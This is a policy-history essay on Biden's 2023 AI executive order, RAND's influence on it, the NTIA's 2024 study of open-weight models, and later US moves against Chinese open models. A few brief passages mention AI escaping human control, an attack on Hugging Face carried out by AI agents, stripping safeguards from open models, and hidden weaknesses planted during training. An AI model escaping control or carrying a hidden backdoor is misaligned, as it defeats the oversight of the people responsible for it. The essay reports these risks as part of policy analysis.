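RAND has the best-documented role in the order of any outside organisation, and it was more worried about open weights than the advocates were. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had been important in shaping the order's requirements on AI companies. It named Matheny and Alstott, who had worked together in Biden's White House before moving to RAND. VentureBeat, discussing the Politico article, adds that RAND received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

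Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, wrote to Matheny about the story on 13 September 2024 (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2024). He cited Politico's claim that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. He also claimed that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, though a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

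Cruz wrote less than eight weeks before a presidential election and presented the order as part of a plan to censor conservatives, which makes his interpretation unreliable. But RAND's spokesperson had confirmed that RAND contributed to the order, so the dispute is over how much it contributed.

Nevo denied that he or his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial, since advising policymakers is what RAND does. His denial covers his own small centre, not Matheny or Alstott. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports, citing aides, that the former president also helped with the order.

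### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified on 19 September, the same day as LeCun but before a different Senate committee. The recommendations in Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, overlap heavily with section 4 in their subjects. They match much less well in what they would require:

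| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports of clusters, and told Commerce to propose checks on foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure from theft and leaks | Required companies to report their security measures |
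| Independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required companies to report test results, with no power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government get legal protection for sharing safety problems with one another | Sections 4.2 to 4.8 contain no such protection |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA must know their customers | Encouraged screening of customers |
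| Suppliers must screen longer pieces of synthetic DNA for danger | Encouraged screening, and made it a condition of federal research funding |

The 10^26 threshold is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because Anderljung and colleagues had discussed the same figure in July. White House officials could have taken it from either source or from elsewhere.

The recommendation that matters for open weights is the one on independent assessment, which the order resembles least. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Assessors would ask whether a model "or its proliferation" would threaten national security, and the government could stop the release of an unsafe model until the developer fixed the problem. He told Hassan that officials could give each model a "green light or a red light".

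Alstott thought release needed oversight because, he said, once a developer publishes a model in full, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". He did not call for a ban on open weights or discuss them at length. In practice, though, his scheme would have set a stricter test for open models, because assessors would have had to consider what any user could do with a copy. Matheny had been more explicit, calling for licences that would stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models.

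If RAND did write much of section 4, its influence helps explain why the order had reporting duties and thresholds, but not why it stopped there. RAND's public advice went further than anything Biden signed, so either someone must have rejected the stronger proposals or RAND's private drafts must have been more modest than its testimony.

RAND's advice also went further than its evidence supported. Alstott testified that existing AI could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan pressed him on the risk, he said that RAND was still running an experiment to measure it and that he could not comment on the interim results. RAND published the results of this 12-team experiment four months later, and they did not support his claim. An official in October 2023 would have been sensible to hesitate before restricting open models on this evidence,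 regardless of what Meta thought.

### What a president could forbid

Biden may have had no clear legal power to stop a company from publishing its model. Executive orders must rest on the Constitution or on powers Congress has granted. He based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defence. For the rules on foreign cloud customers, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

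Neither the Defense Production Act nor the emergency powers act was an easy basis for a ban on publishing model weights. Collecting information about an industry is much closer to the Defense Production Act's usual purpose than forbidding an American company to put a file on its website. The emergency powers act exempts the exchange of informational materials with other countries, and lawyers could have argued that this exemption covers model weights. A ban might also have violated the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. That precedent might not apply to weights, which people cannot read as instructions, but a lawsuit was likely.

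The best evidence for this explanation comes from Alstott. When Romney asked who in government should be responsible for the dangers of AI, Alstott replied that existing agencies, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars, could handle most of them. But he said that no part of government had clear authority over an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, "and so that needs to be created". He suggested a new agency or one of several departments, and left the choice to Congress. Whoever took the job, he said, would need the power to say that "we are not going to let that AI go out".

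Alstott had recently worked on technology and national security at the White House, and he may have been helping to draft the order at about that time. If he thought the government lacked clear authority to hold back even a catastrophic model, White House lawyers may have thought so too. But his opinion is only indirect evidence, because witnesses before Congress tend to recommend things Congress can do, and he also said the Department of Energy already had relevant powers.

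Legal limits do not seem to explain all of the order's restraint. Biden required companies to report what they were training and how it performed in tests. He could probably have used the same legal authority to require them to tell the government before publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but the drafters did not include this. Advance notice would have given officials time to respond, though it would not have stopped a release.

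### Disagreement, caution and export controls

Governments often commission a study when officials cannot agree, and some features of the order fit that explanation. Homeland Security and the NTIA were both to consider publication, on different schedules. Homeland Security had to focus on weapons, while the NTIA had to weigh innovation as well as risk. This arrangement could have resulted from a dispute between security and economic officials, or from an ordinary division of labour in a very long order that gave work to many agencies. No official has publicly described an argument over section 4.6.

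Simple caution is at least as plausible an explanation. At the September hearing, Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was less alarmed than Alstott about chatbots and biological weapons. He said the relevant information was already so easy to get that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved priority. He wanted the government to begin by gathering evidence about harm, and asked how it could avoid regulatory capture if it grew too close to industry.

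These arguments are similar to those of open-model advocates, but Murdick had no model to sell. According to VentureBeat, his centre had received $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which also supported RAND. Someone at the White House who heard his testimony could have reached the idea of section 4.6 without Meta's help.

The Llama 2 calculation also suggests that the government seemed to have little to lose by spending nine months on a study first, since a restriction at 10^26 operations would not have affected any existing model. To cover the best open models of 2023, the drafters would have needed a threshold more than a hundred times lower, which would have affected companies and universities that few people considered dangerous. This explanation fits the numbers well, but it is an inference from them, and no official is known to have stated it.

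The Department of Commerce might also have used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send to foreign countries, as an alternative to an executive order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls, and Alstott named the bureau as one agency that could be given the power to hold back dangerous models. Yet Biden gave the study to the NTIA, which advises on communications policy. The White House may have wanted a broad public discussion, or it may have preferred to keep any decision on exports separate.

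Export controls would have been awkward to apply to open weights because American rules have long exempted most technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, with exceptions for some encryption. Officials would have had to change that principle or make another exception to it. No public record shows what the bureau thought about open weights in October 2023, or whether its views affected section 4.6. The required consultation with the Secretary of State suggests, however, that the drafters had foreign countries in mind.

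### The records that would settle the question

The evidence does not support the claim that the advocates turned a planned restriction into a study. Nobody has found a draft with the restriction, an official who remembers it, or a message asking for its removal. It is plausible that the advocates helped make officials cautious, since Meta dealt directly with the White House that summer and its views were well known. But this is hard to test, because Murdick and even some supporters of licensing gave officials similar reasons for caution.

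Successive drafts of section 4 would be the most useful evidence, especially with dates and agencies' comments. They would show when section 4.6 first appeared and what it replaced, if anything. RAND's own drafts would show whether RAND proposed limits on publication. Cruz asked RAND to provide documents and a detailed account of its role by 27 September 2024, and a full reply would answer many of these questions.

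Visitor logs and calendars could show whether people from Meta, Hugging Face or Andreessen Horowitz met the drafters before 23 October. To learn what they discussed, historians would need notes, emails or the recollections of the people involved. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House's work on AI, would be an obvious person to ask.

Some of these papers may remain closed for a long time. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin to request records of Biden's White House in January 2030, five years after he left office, but he could keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving. The public can request the Department of Commerce's files sooner, though the department can withhold documents from its internal deliberations. The earliest draft of section 4.6 will matter most, because if it already provided only for a consultation and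 a report, there was no restriction for the advocates to remove.

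## The NTIA study and what governments did with it

In July 2024 the NTIA advised Biden not to restrict open weights for the time being, which was most of what the advocates had wanted. It also advised the government to watch for dangerous models and prepare to restrict them later, which would cost far more. Less than six months later, a new president revoked the order that had commissioned the study.

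### Thirty days for comments

The NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, almost four months after Biden signed the order, and gave people until 27 March to reply. It asked what "widely available" should mean, how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, what the benefits were, and which voluntary or legal measures might manage the risks. It also asked how to make plans that would stay useful as the technology changed.

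Officials had accepted part of the advocates' economic case before the first comment arrived. They warned in the Federal Register that innovation may suffer if only a few organisations have access to foundation models, and said that open models could lessen this problem. They cited Seger and colleagues, whose paper is better known for its case against publishing the most capable models, for the point that open models could help people with few resources. Where the final report agrees with the advocates, their submissions were not necessarily the reason.

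On 25 March, two days before the deadline for comments, Mozilla and its allies sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter asking her to protect openness in AI. Unlike the two best-known appeals of 2023, it came before the decision it was meant to influence.

The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) based its findings largely on 332 comments and two public events with experts. Commenters generally agreed that the study should look at marginal risk, but they disagreed about limits on sharing weights. Supporters thought limits were essential to stop malicious people from adapting powerful models, and hoped limits would also keep rival countries from building on American work. Some opponents argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts had held it does for open-source software.

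### What counted as a marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues had compared open models with closed ones and with existing tools. The NTIA set a stricter test, with three conditions that a risk or benefit had to meet:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than with other technology, such as a search engine, and greater than with AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
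3. It comes from future models, over and above what published models already make possible. (This condition matters only for policies that would restrict weights.)

The second condition excluded the best-documented harm, sexual images of children and of real adults who never consented. People make these images with models far below the NTIA's cut-off of 10 billion parameters. Restricting larger models would not stop them, so leaving the images out was logical. But the study's main finding, a lack of evidence for restrictions, therefore applies only to one class of large open models.

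The cut-off was already out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and therefore fell outside the definition. Yet the NTIA noted that it beat the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion and fell inside, on a number of tests. Meta trained the newer model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

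slightly less than the 8.4 × 10^23 for Llama 2. A rule based on parameters would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. A rule based on computation would have treated them almost alike, and also missed the improvement. The NTIA recommended that officials consider ten factors, including the training data, the model's measured abilities and how many people use it.

The third condition raises a harder problem because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only when it is too late to restrict it. The NTIA admitted this but argued that a ban would leave researchers with fewer models to study, depriving the government of the evidence it needed. This argument is reasonable for harms that a society can absorb and then correct, but weak for a pandemic.

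The agency's solution was to study closed models. It expected open models to match the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years, so officials could test a leading closed model to learn what abilities anyone might later be able to download.

### What the NTIA made of the evidence

The NTIA wrote, with surprising firmness, that no current model, open or closed, gave any more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. RAND had found no extra help in an experiment with 12 teams, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest amount. It would have been safer to say that nobody had shown any. The agency was more careful about cyberattacks, where it thought models might add most in the near term by helping with phishing and similar deception. It also mentioned a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees'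 login credentials.

The NTIA discussed the fear that had started the debate, AI escaping human control, only in an endnote. Biden's order had listed this as one of three examples of serious danger. The NTIA called the risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and said it could not meaningfully discuss the subject further. It added that people can remove an open model's safeguards and run it with more permissions than its developer intended.

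The NTIA's decision to set the subject aside was defensible in July 2024. The attack on Hugging Face two years later removed the agency's reason for doing so, even though the agents involved ran on closed models. A new version of the study would need a chapter on the subject.

### Three options and a plan

The NTIA compared three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of certain models through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, but it would slow safety research and could drive talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing similar models, the danger would remain despite the US restrictions.

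The second policy was to monitor models and build the ability to respond. It would give the government time to learn, but at considerable public expense, and companies would have to hand over information that might include trade secrets. The third was to leave open models alone or promote them. That would burden developers least, but the government would struggle to understand the risks or do anything about them.

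The NTIA chose monitoring, and added some promotion, such as subsidies and computing power for researchers. Its plan had three steps:

- **Collect evidence.** The government should fund research, encourage audits and, where it has the authority, compel them, especially for closed models more advanced than any open one. For each risk it should choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and list possible responses.
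- **Evaluate it.** Officials should compare the warning signs with the thresholds. They should also measure what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.
- **Act on it.** If the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to a class of models. It could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

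An appendix shows how this might work for the risk that a model helps someone in the United States build a weapon. Officials would ask how much education a person needs to succeed with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. In the table of the NTIA's suggested responses, "Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for certain classes of model. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

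| Where the materials come from | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
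| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the 16 cases in the NTIA's grid, and the only response in two of them. The agency stressed that the grid illustrates a method and does not propose thresholds. Even so, the grid makes it hard to describe the study as a plain endorsement of open weights. In the short web summary in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency also keeps open the option of restricting certain classes of weights.

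The NTIA suggested that the government might use export-control law or ask Congress for new powers, but it did not examine in detail whether the president already had the authority to restrict publication. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Its plan therefore depended on hiring people and paying for tests, and a report to the president could not supply the staff or the money.

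### How far the NTIA agreed with the advocates

Meta, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz had all made their arguments to Congress or the White House by the time of the consultation, so readers can compare the study with those arguments point by point.

They agreed most about competition. The NTIA accepted that open weights let a start-up build a product without paying to train a model, and protect it from a supplier that might cut off a potential rival. But it thought that open weights might do little for competition among the most advanced models, and might not bring lasting benefits unless people also had computing power, data and skilled staff. It warned that a company might give a model away to set the standard and push competitors out. It also worried that a large choice of open models could make the market look more diverse than it was. Widder and colleagues had raised these concerns in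 2023, but Andreessen Horowitz had not volunteered any of them.

The NTIA shared the advocates' enthusiasm for outside safety research but disagreed with their tendency to treat open and closed models as equally exposed to abuse. It pointed out that the measures companies use against abuse of a closed service, such as filtering requests, do not reliably work once people have the weights. The agency also recommended funding interpretability research, which implies that the black box problem had not been solved, contrary to what Andreessen Horowitz had told Biden.

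LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, not models. The NTIA partly agreed. It thought the most effective way to reduce a risk would often be to act downstream of the weights, where people use a model or obtain dangerous materials. But it kept restrictions on the models themselves, including licences before release, among the possible responses.

Casado had warned the Senate that regulation would help China. The NTIA wrote that restrictions might push researchers and investors to other countries, but that open publication might help rival countries catch up. It did not say which effect would be larger.

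The NTIA's overall position was closer to Mozilla's than to Andreessen Horowitz's or Meta's. Surman had asked for binding rules and a minimum standard for responsible release, while opposing a licence that would amount to a ban. The NTIA wanted the government to define which models should be tested before developers publish their weights, and to make the results as public as possible. This went against the view, at least on paper, that openness made such oversight unnecessary.

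The advocates did well on the burden of proof, though. The NTIA's plan put it on the government, which would need significant evidence of risk before it could restrict anything. The agency argued that restrictions would hurt everyone who builds on open models. That is a fair reason, but the plan makes the outcome depend on how hard the government looks for evidence.

### What became of the plan

The first step began fairly well. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Department of Commerce, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company. The NTIA had named the institute's planned tests of leading models as a way to anticipate what open models could later do.

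Commerce was slower to require reports from developers. It proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not adopted it when Biden left office. In its last days, his administration issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the export rule.

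Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The NTIA's recommendations had never been binding, so there was little to repeal, but the revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports and the political backing for a long programme of monitoring. Nothing in the revocation suggests that Trump objected to the NTIA's conclusion about open weights.

His administration went further in their favour. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as valuable to start-ups, companies with sensitive data and academics, and as possible global standards. It left the decision to publish with developers and promised a supportive environment for those who did, including better access to computing power. It also gave the NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models, the job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

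The plan kept some of the monitoring. It directed the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of several DeepSeek models with American ones. It found the DeepSeek models less capable and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. This was a useful test of open-weight models, but the center ran it after the weights were already public.

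The plan lacks its middle step, the thresholds that would tell officials when to act. No agency appears to have published a completed version of the NTIA's grid for any real risk. Without one, the government would have to start deliberating when a worrying ability appeared. The NTIA's study took nine months from the order to the report. Open models trailed closed ones by an estimated four to seven months in 2026, so they would probably have the ability before another study of that length was finished.

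They also lacked basic information about use, one of the ten factors on the NTIA's list. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track.

### Tests for closed models only

The government returned to testing in June 2026, when Trump signed an order under which officials could get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for these tests that excluded American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American media. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and cyberattack abilities.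 The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the details come from unnamed people who knew about it.

Part of this resembles what the NTIA had recommended, because tests of closed models give officials early notice of what open models will soon do, though that notice helps only if someone uses it. The NTIA had also wanted some open models tested before their weights became widely available, but the framework dropped those tests.

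The American framework of 2026 dropped checks on open models at the wrong stage, at least for safety, because the test before release is the last chance to stop an open model. Meta and Mistral were among the companies that agreed to such tests at Bletchley. Under the framework, an open developer is expected to do less than Meta had accepted three years earlier.

Two practical arguments support the exemption. The best American open models trailed the closed ones, so testing both could mean looking for the same abilities twice. A small company or university might also find a 30-day wait harder than OpenAI would. But these are arguments for exempting weaker models, and a threshold based on ability would do that without exempting open-weight models in general. According to Xinhua, officials might still review an open model later if it made a breakthrough. They would have to know about the breakthrough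 before the developer published the model.

The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported in November that the exemption was a win for Nvidia and other supporters of open weights. It quoted a White House official who described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. Unnamed sources also said that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had personally intervened to have Nvidia's board reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open weights. The White House would not comment on that connection. If the sources are right, a leading advocate had a kind of access to a president in 2026 that nobody has documented for 2023.

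### The argument moves to Chinese models

By 2026 the most serious American proposals for restricting open weights concerned Chinese models and had little to do with human extinction or biological weapons. The three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Chinese models were cheaper than those of OpenAI and Anthropic and good enough for many businesses. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor had built its own model on one from Moonshot AI. A US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

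Officials had considered several ways to discourage this, as ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July, citing Axios. In 2025 the Department of Commerce had looked at adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to deal with. Officials had also considered limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models.

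The first firm decision covered only one company, and only on the government's own computers. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reported on 19 October that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that used its models. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed the order on 24 July, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The industry letter in defence of open weights has the same date. The order does not apply to national security systems, allows agencies to request exceptions, and requires a yearly review.

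The department's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's online service than to its open weights. It objected that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information when people open accounts, and might give the Chinese authorities what officials type. It also cited flaws in the company's iPhone app. None of these problems would affect an agency that ran downloaded weights on its own computers. The ban on third-party tools therefore rests mainly on the department's warning that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, which is the kind of claim the NTIA's evaluation programme was meant to check.

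Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the order in his committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and promoted his own broader bill, which would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries in federal systems. On 20 November he and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, released their committees' report. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

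The chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which the government later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison illustrates the risk of dependence well but fits poorly on control, because Huawei could keep sending software updates to installed equipment, while Moonshot AI cannot access a copy of its model on an American company's server. A weakness hidden during training would still be there, however. Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves, and the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect them. If that is true, possible responses include banning the models and developing better tests.

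The two chairmen, Garbarino and Moolenaar, found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price businesses wanted, and they proposed a national initiative to produce one. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. LeCun had told senators in 2023 that a shared open model would become an industry standard and spread American values. The chairmen now accused Beijing of using open models to do much the same for China. They shared his view that open models spread influence, and concluded that the government should fund American ones and keep Chinese ones out of its own systems.

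The administration was more hesitant about private companies. In November it considered requiring them to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, hoping to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Hindustan Times reported that it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the government. American officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Cursor still told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of the geopolitical risk. Public pressure may therefore have some effect before any rule exists.

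Officials were more willing to act on chips. On 16 November the administration issued rules to limit China's remote use of advanced American chips for training, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) had argued in September that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint because a Chinese company needs a great many of them to train the next model, but any American with an internet connection can download the current one.

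A federal purchasing ban also avoids that difficulty, since the government can decide what runs on its own computers and what its contractors use. The weights would stay online, and other American companies could still download them. The software industry was still worried enough to lobby. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance had asked legislators to preserve access to the models, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs.
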